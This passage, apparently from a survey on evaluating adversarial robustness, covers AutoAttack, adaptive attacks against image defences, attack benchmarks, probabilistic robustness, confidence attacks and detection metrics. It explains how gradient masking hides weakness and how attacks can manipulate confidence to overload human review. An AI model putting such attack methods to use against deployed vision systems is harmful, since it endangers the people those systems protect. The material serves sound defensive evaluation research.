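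The second part can occur even with a perfect search. Suppose an attack can reach two images of a truck. On the first, the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each. On the second, it gives "truck" 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the right label, so it is higher on the first image. An attack that maximises it would therefore choose the first image, which the model classifies correctly, over the second, which it misclassifies. Xia and colleagues found this pattern in failed attacks on an adversarially trained network, where the attack had spread the probability over many wrong labels.

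Cross-entropy also causes problems when a model is very confident. When the probability of the right label is close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were almost all zero. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, made PGD much more effective.

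#### AutoAttack's four components

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid such failures without any tuning by the user. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- The first is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss or the best result has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best image found so far. This component uses cross-entropy.
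- The second is the same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The loss in the second component is the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities). In its untargeted form, it is

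−(score of the right label − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the right label scores 10 and the next two labels score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/500, which is also −0.4, so extreme confidence no longer makes the gradient vanish. Changing the loss reduced robust accuracy more than the new step size did. Over 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy. The automatic step size lowered this to 54.00%, and replacing the loss lowered it to 48.53%.

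Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that do not use randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the original paper's figure was 0.03 points lower, but it came from an attack with 180 restarts that used much more computation.

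Three of the CIFAR-10 models show why AutoAttack needs several components. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the last column gives the robust accuracy reported in the original paper.

| Model | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Second | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
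| Third | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the first model, which is a fairly typical adversarially trained one, all the gradient-based components give similar results. The second model appears almost fully robust under PGD with cross-entropy but has no robustness. On the third, FAB fools the model on no additional images, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, is the strongest component. Large differences between the components' results are therefore a warning sign of gradient masking, and testers should report these results as well as the total.

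#### Attacks designed for one defence

AutoAttack runs the same way on every model, so it does not replace adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends designing adaptive attacks once the defence is complete, and new ones if the defenders then change it. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to a test on data the developers have not seen. It also recommends running many attacks and keeping the best one for each image, as Tramèr and Boneh did with their three ℓ2 attacks on MNIST.

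Adaptive attacks have long succeeded against image defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how later researchers found that seven of nine defences at a 2018 conference relied on gradient masking. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The developers of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, so the presence of an adaptive attack in a paper is little evidence of the attack's quality.

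Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Some of their strategies worked on several defences, but none would have worked on all 13. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not dispute the need for attacks designed for particular defences. Their approach works best on ordinary adversarially trained networks. These networks make up most of the RobustBench rankings, and stronger attacks have seldom changed their results by much. An automatic attack has more ways to fail against a defence with an unusual component, such as a detector or a random transformation.

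*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that adversarial training and randomised smoothing have held up better than other defences. Adversarial training still works against adaptive attacks, but it takes a lot of compute for large models and protects poorly against perturbation types it wasn't trained on. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It comes with a proof of robustness within a perturbation budget, but the proven budgets are usually smaller than what a person could notice.

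### Searching for the best attack

Since the measured score depends on the attack, researchers have tried to identify the strongest one. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) splits well-known attacks into interchangeable parts: four losses, three ways of choosing which features to change, three norms and four optimisers. Two further options, a random starting point and a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid, can each be on or off. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

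They ran all 576 attacks on seven datasets, including images, phishing websites, network traffic and malware. For each attack, they plotted model accuracy against perturbation budget. The lowest accuracy across all attacks at each budget formed a lower envelope, and the attacks whose curves were closest to it ranked highest. No single attack matched the envelope at every budget.

Some of the new combinations were much more efficient than the known attacks. On MNIST, the best new ℓ2 attack needed half the budget of Carlini and Wagner's attack to bring accuracy below 1%. In ℓ∞, the best new attack needed a budget only 8% smaller than the best known one, which suggests that researchers were already close to the limit in that norm.

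Judging attacks by whether they brought accuracy below 1% was misleading. Two known ℓ2 attacks, DeepFool and FAB, lowered accuracy sharply with almost no perturbation, but counted as failures because they stalled before reaching 1%. Sheatsley and colleagues take this as a reason to compare whole curves.

The ranking of attacks also depended on the model. For ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, the ten that worked best against an ordinary network had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. Tuning an attack on an undefended model is therefore poor preparation for testing a defence. Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not hold for the other six datasets in any norm.

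#### AttackBench

The 576 attacks share one codebase, but testers usually download attacks from public libraries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. It limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, counting passes rather than iterations because some attacks use several passes per iteration.

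AttackBench's reference is an imaginary best attack that uses the smallest perturbation any of the attacks found for each image. This is stricter than Sheatsley and colleagues' envelope, which picks one attack for all the images at each budget. An attack's optimality on a model is

(clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best curve)

where ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A perfect attack scores 1, and an attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

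For model B above, the best curve has an area of 0.8 and reaches zero at 1.3. Suppose a weaker attack finds perturbations of 0.4, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.3 on the first four inputs and fails on the fifth. If the failure counts as 1.3, the area is 0.9 and the optimality is (1.3 − 0.9) / (1.3 − 0.8) = 0.8. Yet at a budget of 0.35, this attack would give a robust accuracy of 100%, when the true figure is 60%.

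The choice of attack mattered most in ℓ0. On CIFAR-10, the best ℓ0 attack had an optimality of 98.4% and the fifth best 39.3%. In ℓ∞, the top five were all between 90.8% and 97.6%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so combining attacks gives a better estimate than using only the best one.

Different implementations of the same attack also gave very different results. AutoAttack's version of PGD had an optimality of 90.9% in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 with its original code, but about 26% in the ART library. ART used five random starting points instead of one, which exhausted the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original code had an optimality of 36.2%, compared with 95.9% for another library. The original code used cross-entropy by default, while the other library used the difference of logits ratio.

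Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. Running an attack with an unlimited budget can reveal a fault, because the attack could then replace the whole image and should succeed every time. One implementation succeeded on only 38% of images. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in a later overview, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, that a robustness certificate based on a faulty attack could be invalid. They also note that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust.

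Optimality is relative to the other attacks in the comparison. All 102 implementations use gradients, so if a model masks its gradients well enough to defeat them all, the best of them still scores close to 100%.

### Adversarial Frontiers

*Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, ranks defences using a single procedure that combines minimal perturbations, attack optimality and a query limit. The 30 defences are 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models, each tested on 1,000 images per norm.

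The researchers started with seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of AutoAttack's PGD that adjusts its budget for each image as it runs. They added variants with random starting points and particular target labels. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, counting forward and backward passes separately. Running everything would be too expensive for routine use, so they chose a combination for each norm with a greedy procedure:

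1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every attack, calculate how much a few hundred more queries would raise the combination's average optimality.
3. Give the queries to the attack with the largest gain per query.
4. Repeat until the limit is reached or nothing improves the result.

The procedure produced combinations of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the one before. Extra queries can lower a measured curve but never raise it, so a tester comparing defences can stop early if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000.

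#### Comparison with AutoAttack

The researchers used 17 of the 30 models to choose the combinations and compared them with AutoAttack on the other 13. At 12,000 queries, the combinations were at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known curve on all 13 models in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞.

At the usual budgets, the new combinations improved only modestly on AutoAttack, lowering measured robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average in ℓ2 and 0.6 points in ℓ1. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. The largest difference was for an ImageNet model in ℓ2, whose measured robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack also needed fewer queries on these models, at most about 7,000, although in ℓ2 the new method was already at least as strong with 4,000. AutoAttack therefore remains a sound choice for the standard ℓ∞ test, and the new method's main advantages are that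 it produces whole curves and covers ℓ0.

The results on the 13 models were almost as good as on the 17, with average optimality differing by less than 0.4 percentage points. But nine of the 13 come from the same papers or model collections as models among the 17, so a new kind of defence would be a harder test.

#### The Defense Optimality Index

The researchers rank the defences against a hypothetical ideal model that is as robust on each image as the best model in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the ideal model's curve. It resembles the competitiveness ratio in MultiRobustBench, which instead uses a model trained on the attack as the reference.

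For models A and B, the larger minimal perturbations are 0.6, 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, with a mean of 0.94. Since each area equals a mean minimal perturbation,

DOI of A = 0.6 / 0.94 = 63.8%

DOI of B = 0.8 / 0.94 = 85.1%

Neither model reaches 100%, because A is better on the first two inputs and B on the other three. Within one norm, DOI divides every model's area by the same number, so it ranks models in the same order as their mean minimal perturbation. It therefore has the weakness of the mean described above. It ranks B above A and does not show that A is far better at a budget of 0.5.

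#### How rankings change with the budget

The study recalculated AutoAttack's rankings at ten budgets. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the rankings across these budgets. On ImageNet with ℓ∞ perturbations, all ten models moved at least two places.

Some of these changes in rank are probably due to chance. At very small budgets, most models are close to their clean accuracy, and at very large ones they are all close to zero, so a difference of a few images out of 1,000 can move a model several places. Other changes are clearly real. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model has 71.1% robust accuracy and a model trained on three norms has 58.9%, but their order reverses at larger budgets. In ℓ∞, the study found only one pair of models that swapped places above the usual budget. Using a single budget is therefore a bigger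 problem for ℓ2 rankings than for the ℓ∞ rankings that most papers use.

#### How rankings change with the norm

Changing the norm made a larger difference than changing the budget. The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of five CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack, and their DOI ranks among the 20 models in two of the norms.

| Trained on | ℓ1 at 12 | ℓ2 at 0.5 | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | DOI rank in ℓ1 | DOI rank in ℓ∞ |
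|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, large network | 9.1 | 64.2 | 66.5 | 14 | 1 |
| ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 5.3 | 65.7 | 57.6 | 16 | 9 |
| ℓ2, ResNet-18 | 43.1 | 77.1 | 44.1 | 2 | 12 |
| ℓ1 | 52.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 1 | 16 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3 | 58.9 | 35.5 | 3 | 15 |

The first model is the best of the 20 in ℓ∞, with 66.5% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy in ℓ1 is only 9.1%. The 12,000-query combination lowers the ℓ1 figure to 7.8%. The model trained on ℓ1 still has 52.0% accuracy at the same ℓ1 budget, so the budget is not impossibly large. Choosing by the ℓ∞ ranking alone would mean picking a model with almost no protection against sparser changes.

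The two ResNet-18 networks allow a fairer comparison because they have the same design and come from the same paper. The network trained on ℓ2 scores 13.5 points lower in ℓ∞ than the one trained on ℓ∞, but 37.8 points higher in ℓ1 and 11.4 points higher in ℓ2. This supports Kang and colleagues' earlier finding that ℓ2 training protects against a wider range of perturbations.

The ℓ2-trained network also does better in all three norms than the model trained on all three. The two models differ in more than the perturbation types used in training, so this result does not show that training on several norms is a mistake.

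On ImageNet, the model rankings are more similar across norms. The same five models are the top five in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and three of them are also the top three in ℓ∞.

#### What the index leaves out

A DOI value is meaningful only relative to the pool of models used to compute it. Suppose we add a third model to the pool of A and B, with a minimal perturbation of 2.0 on the first input and 0.1 on the others. The ideal model's mean rises from 0.94 to 1.22, and the scores of A and B fall to 49.2% and 65.6%, although neither model has changed and their order stays the same. The researchers have published a fixed pool so that later results will be comparable.

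Large budgets create a more serious problem because the area includes every budget up to the point where the ideal model fails on all images, and the correct answer may have changed by then. For example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the midpoint. Xia and colleagues assume that a norm ball contains only images that look the same to people. If so, a norm test understates the danger. But at large budgets the ball also contains images that look completely different, and a model gets credit for keeping an answer that is no longer correct.

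In an extreme case, a classifier that always answers "truck" has 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under every attack, so its area over the full ℓ∞ range from 0 to 1 is 0.1. A model with perfect accuracy up to 16/255, twice the usual budget, and none beyond it has a smaller area, 0.063. ARA avoids this absurd result by subtracting the accuracy of guessing, and expected viable performance avoids it by not counting accuracy below a threshold, which is 25% by default for ten classes. Stopping the DOI's area at a budget where people can still recognise the images would reduce the problem, but it would mean choosing a budget again.

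The attack pool also contains only gradient-based attacks that measure perturbations with norms. It has no equivalent of Square Attack, the component that revealed the third model's weakness in the AutoAttack table. A defence that masks its gradients could therefore appear to have very large minimal perturbations. It would rank too high and would also raise the ideal curve, which would lower every other model's score. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not test such defences faithfully, and they suggest adding black-box attacks, patches and changes to an image's content. The calculation needs only a distance for each image, so it would still work, but patches and colour shifts have no common unit of distance, so each would need its own curve.

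## Studies of failure rates, class differences and confidence

Robust accuracy and scores based on minimal perturbations depend on the most harmful perturbation that an attack finds for each input. They don't measure how common harmful perturbations are. Suppose 1% of the allowed perturbations cause an error on one photograph and 90% do on another. Robust accuracy counts both photographs as failures, although random noise would rarely cause an error on the first and usually would on the second.

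### Probabilistic robustness

Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed estimating the proportion of perturbed inputs that cause a failure. For a classifier f and an input x with correct label y, probabilistic robustness is

PR(x) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y for a random δ from a stated distribution within the budget

The two photographs have a probabilistic robustness of 99% and 10%. The score for a model is the average over its test inputs.

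A model can have almost perfect probabilistic robustness and no robust accuracy. For example, a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images could give each of an image's 3,072 values a weight of the same size, w. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε pushes every value in the harmful direction and changes the score by 3,072 × ε × w. Uniform random noise with the same budget pushes about half the values each way, so the effects mostly cancel and the change has a standard deviation of only 32 × ε × w. The attacker's change is 96 standard deviations from the average, so random sampling would practically never find it.

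#### Why rare failures need many samples

The simplest method of estimation is to draw random perturbations and count how many leave the answer correct. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws 100 per image. This gives a precise average over a test set, because 9,000 images supply 900,000 draws, but the estimate for any single image is imprecise. If 1% of an image's perturbations cause an error, 100 draws have a 37% chance of including none of them.

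A tester who sees no failures in N draws can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For 100 draws, that bound is 3%. Showing that the failure rate for a single image is below one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure.

Webb and colleagues reduced the number of model runs needed by using multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A program draws perturbations and keeps those that bring the model closest to an error, for example the top tenth. It makes new perturbations by small random moves from these, keeps the top tenth again, and continues until some of them cause errors. If this takes six stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the program uses thousands of model runs instead of millions. If the search finds no failure, the result is still a statistical estimate, not a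 proof.

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists 15 papers on measuring probabilistic robustness and related quantities, including one on a faster estimator that uses gradients. Most concern pixel noise in image classification, two concern changes such as rotation, and one concerns altered characters in the prompts of image generators.

#### The choice of noise

Probabilistic robustness depends on the noise distribution, which testers seldom know. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore look for the distribution that gives the lowest score. They learn a mixture of several noise patterns from training images, then measure accuracy on test images under random draws from that mixture. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, as percentages of the images that each network originally classified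 correctly.

| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.21 | 95.28 | 76.29 | 0.00 |
| WideResNet-50 | 96.25 | 94.20 | 81.32 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.94 | 92.42 | 86.84 | 0.00 |
| VGG16 | 93.36 | 89.08 | 74.53 | 0.00 |

ResNet-18 ranks first of the four models under uniform noise but third under learned noise. The choice of noise can therefore change both the models' scores and which one looks more reliable.

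Learned noise gives a lower score than a fixed distribution, but as with attacks, that score is only an upper bound on the lowest possible one. In another experiment on ResNet-18, the score was 64.88% when the mixture could depend only on the image's correct label, and 76.27% when the noise could depend on both the label and the image. The more flexible version could have matched the lower score by ignoring the image, so its search must have missed noise that would have lowered the score further.

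The score also depends on which distributions the program is allowed to use. If it could use any distribution, it could put all the probability on the worst perturbation for each image, and the score would equal robust accuracy.

### PRBench

PRBench compares training methods on 229 models, seven datasets and ten network designs. It reports clean accuracy, robust accuracy under four attacks, probabilistic robustness at several noise budgets, training time, and the share of images with a probabilistic robustness above a threshold such as 99%. This share can differ between models with the same average probabilistic robustness. For example, a model that fails on 2% of the perturbations of every image and a model that fails on every perturbation of 2% of the images both average 98%, but the share above 99% is 0% for the first and 98% for the second.

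PRBench covers ordinary training, adversarial training and noise-based methods, which train on either one random perturbation per image or mainly the most harmful of 20. It also covers a hybrid called AT-PR, which runs several attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors. Removing a larger region should prevent more random failures.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. The adversarial training used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. "PR" counts only images the model classified correctly without noise. The last two columns multiply PR by clean accuracy to approximate the share of all noisy images the model gets right.

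| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.12 | All images at 0.03 | All images at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Most harmful of 20 random draws | 89.91 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 88.7 | 61.4 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| Adversarial, clean logit pairing | 81.47 | 49.05 | 99.53 | 94.54 | 81.1 | 77.0 |
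| Hybrid, AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 86.1 | 82.4 |

The methods rank differently on probabilistic robustness and AutoAttack score. AT-PR has the best probabilistic robustness at a budget of 0.03, but the lowest AutoAttack score among the methods that resist AutoAttack at all. Clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed images, has the best AutoAttack score. However, the differences in probabilistic robustness at 0.03 are small, with all the adversarial training methods and AT-PR scoring between 99.27% and 99.68%.

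Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest there may be little practical need for separate training methods. This conclusion depends on excluding images that the model misclassifies without noise. They argue that resisting noise on such an image has no value because the model only keeps a wrong answer. That is a good reason to count these images as failures, but excluding them hides how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

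Over all images, training on uniform noise is about ten points better than PGD training at a budget of 0.03, but PGD training is 13 points better at 0.12. Training on Gaussian noise does better still. By the same calculation, it gets 92.8% of all noisy images right at 0.03 and 79.6% at 0.12, where it matches PGD training. Noise training also takes 3 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD training. For someone concerned only with random noise, noise training is the better choice in this comparison.

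PRBench also reports how much lower each score is on test images than on training images. For PGD training, the reported gap in probabilistic robustness at 0.03 is 11.4 points. The test score is 99.63%, so the training score can be at most 0.37 points higher. The reported gap must therefore refer to a different quantity, probably one that includes the misclassified images. This makes the finding that noise-based methods have smaller gaps hard to compare with the scores in the table.

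#### Training on less extreme examples

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a limit on how often random noise can cause an error. In simple terms, their theorem is

failure probability ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss on any misclassified perturbation)

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, because the model gives the right label a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.05 under noise would therefore limit the failure probability to about 7% (0.05/0.69).

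Improving this limit means reducing the average loss under noise, which ordinary noise training also does. The new method instead draws adversarial examples and weights each in proportion to exp(−c × loss), where c is a constant. With c = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the example with the higher loss has less influence on training. The method consistently improved probabilistic robustness in the experiments, and its weights also helped ordinary PGD training.

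### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Zhao argues that worst-case robustness suits security and probabilistic robustness suits reliability. Engineers already describe safety-critical systems by failure rates, such as failures per hour or per activation of an emergency shutdown. Many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable level, and a single harmful perturbation that nobody is looking for may barely change that risk.

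*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a related case for training models to resist most perturbations instead of all of them. It proves that this requires no more examples than ordinary training, while adversarial training can require arbitrarily many.

A network with high probabilistic robustness can still make frequent errors. If a camera records 30 frames per second and independent noise causes an error in 1% of them, the system makes an error about every three seconds. At this error rate, an attacker who only tries random noise has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. An attacker who can compute gradients may need only a few steps, and the noise-trained network's 99.12% score gives no protection against that.

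A tester also has to know which inputs a system will receive. A 1% failure rate on night-time images matters more for a vehicle that drives mostly at night, so Zhao recommends combining the result for each input with how often such inputs occur. He adds that safety also depends on backups, human oversight and other parts of the system.

### Differences between classes and between errors

Averages over a test set can also hide differences between classes. A robust accuracy of 50% on ten equally large classes could mean 50% in every class, or 90% in five classes and 10% in the others.

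Wang and colleagues' experiments with learned noise show that classes can differ in which noise patterns harm them most. When the program had to use the same mixture of patterns for every image, ResNet-18 scored 73.25% at a budget of 16/255. When the mixture could differ between classes, the score fell to 64.88%. At 8/255, it fell from 91.10% to 86.51%. These figures do not show which classes are weakest.

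Reporting accuracy for the weakest class requires many test images per class. The full CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, which gives a sampling margin of about three percentage points at 50% robust accuracy. A random sample of 1,000 images has only about 100 per class, which raises the margin to about ten points. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. If every class had a true robust accuracy of 50%, the lowest measured class accuracy would be around 27% by chance. Testers can reduce this problem by identifying the weakest classes on one set of images and measuring their accuracy on another.

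Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose that under attack, one driving system mistakes 30 trucks for cars and another mistakes ten pedestrians for empty road. The second makes fewer errors, but most people would consider it more dangerous. If a tester assigns a weight of 1 to each truck error and 20 to each pedestrian error, the weighted totals are 30 and 200. These weights depend on the application, so they cannot be the same for every benchmark.

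An ordinary untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so adding up the severity of the errors it causes would understate the danger. It may stop when a pedestrian is labeled as a cyclist, even though a slightly longer search could have produced the label "empty road". To measure severe errors, a tester needs targeted attacks that aim for the most dangerous wrong labels, and should report how often they succeed.

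### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can also do damage without changing a model's answers, and so without lowering its robust accuracy. Suppose a hospital's program sends an image to a doctor whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. Lowering the confidence in a correct diagnosis from 95% to 60% creates unnecessary work, and doing so for many images could overwhelm the staff. Raising the confidence in a wrong diagnosis from 60% to 95% lets the error through without review.

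*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that lowers the model's confidence on images it classifies correctly and raises it on images it gets wrong, without changing the predicted label. The attacker has to know the correct labels to decide whether to raise or lower confidence on each image.

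#### The range of uncertainty an attacker can reach

Ledda and colleagues measure how far an attacker can move a model's uncertainty in either direction. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain. It reaches its maximum when all labels are equally likely, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for 1,000.

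For each image, one attack makes the model overconfident by raising the probability of the predicted label, and another makes it underconfident by pushing all the class probabilities closer together. The uncertainty span is the difference in entropy between the two outputs. The underconfidence attack may also change the predicted label, so the span includes some misclassifications as well as changes in confidence.

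The study tested 15 CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models from RobustBench, using 8,000 test images per dataset and 150 steps of PGD. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models. "Underconfidence" is accuracy minus average confidence, in percentage points, so a negative value means overconfidence.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Mean uncertainty span | Underconfidence, clean | After overconfidence attack | After underconfidence attack |
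|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Addepalli, 2022) | 52.48% | 0.335 | 39 | 29 | 44 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 (Peng, 2023) | 71.07% | 0.368 | 27 | 19 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom, 2019) | 49.25% | 0.821 | 9 | −6 | 22 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Xu, 2023) | 63.89% | 0.920 | 15 | 4 | 33 |

Robust accuracy only weakly predicts the uncertainty span. The 2022 ResNet-18 has the smallest reliable span but ranks 13th of 15 in robust accuracy, while the 2023 WideResNet has the largest span and ranks eighth. The rank correlation between high robust accuracy and a small span is about 0.44 across 14 of the CIFAR-10 models and about 0.55 across the eight ImageNet models. With so few models, correlations of this size could be due to chance.

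The CIFAR-10 calculation leaves out the model with what appears to be the best span, 0.149. This is the model whose RobustBench score fell by 7.1 points under a stronger attack than AutoAttack. Ledda and colleagues mark its result as unreliable because the model probably masks its gradients, which their attacks rely on. A measured uncertainty span is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

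A small span can also mean that the model is always unsure. The ResNet-18 from 2022 has 85.7% clean accuracy, but its average confidence is only about 47%. A model that gave every label nearly the same probability would have almost no span, but its confidence would be useless. Testers should therefore report the span together with calibration, which measures how well confidence matches accuracy.

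#### Why adversarially trained models are underconfident

Ledda and colleagues give a theoretical explanation for a problem with two classes. Suppose the true probability of the more likely class is z, and an attacker can change the model's probability by β. Ordinary training leads towards an output of z, but adversarial training leads towards

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the output is 0.74, and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. The higher starting entropy should make it harder for an attacker to reach extreme confidence.

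The experiments partly support this. After the overconfidence attack, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models were overconfident on average. The most affected ImageNet model went from one point of overconfidence to 28. But all 23 models had adversarial training, so the main experiment doesn't compare them with models trained without it. The claim that adversarial training protects confidence relies on the theory and on the same group's earlier attacks on undefended models.

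#### Images from unfamiliar classes

Many systems use high entropy as a sign that an image belongs to none of the classes they were trained on. Ledda and colleagues tested this by adding 800 images from ten unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes to the CIFAR-10 test images, then making the model overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. They measured how often a random unfamiliar image had higher entropy than a random familiar one, where guessing would give 50%.

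For the WideResNet with the largest span, this figure fell from 84.0% to 58.7% at a budget of 4/255 and to 34.8% at 8/255, where the model was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than about the familiar ones. For the other five models, the figure was between 64.2% and 68% at 8/255. The WideResNet's robust accuracy of 63.89% does not reflect this weakness.

### Object detection and segmentation

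An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, so it can give many right and wrong answers for a single image. Testers compare each box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a box of 10 by 10 pixels is offset horizontally by two pixels from a true box of the same size, their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. If it is offset by five pixels, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. With the common threshold of 0.5, only the closer box counts as correct, and it must also have the right label.

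Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall as the confidence threshold changes, and mean average precision (mAP) averages this over the classes.

An attack can hide objects, invent them or give them the wrong label. Suppose a detector finds all ten pedestrians in a scene with no false boxes:

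| Attack | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hides five pedestrians | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Invents ten with higher confidence than the real ones | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Invents ten with lower confidence than the real ones | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Average precision is the same whether the attack hides five people or invents ten with high confidence, although a car might hit someone in the first case and brake for nothing in the second. Pedestrians invented with low confidence do not affect the score, but the car could still brake for them if its confidence threshold is low enough. A robustness test for detectors should report hidden, invented and mislabelled objects separately, at the threshold the system will use.

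A segmentation model labels every pixel in an image. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly, while mean IoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class, averaged over the classes. If a pedestrian covers 1% of a street scene and an attack makes the model label the whole scene as background, pixel accuracy is still 99%. The IoU is 99% for background and 0% for the pedestrian, so the mean is 49.5%.

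Detection and segmentation scores fall gradually as an attack grows stronger, whereas a classifier's prediction for an image is either right or wrong. To report a minimal perturbation for a detector or segmentation model, a tester has to decide what counts as failure, such as one missed pedestrian or an IoU below 0.5. The attack should then search for that failure, because an attack that maximises the number of wrong pixels might make the model mislabel large areas of sky but still label the pedestrian correctly.

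## Human studies of whether distance measures match visible change

Testers use a norm budget as a proxy for whether a person would give the perturbed image the same label as the original, which they rarely check directly. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

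Human studies have asked three different questions about perturbed images:

- Noticeability: can a person tell that anything has changed?
- Similarity: how alike do the two images look?
- Label preservation: would a person still give the same label?

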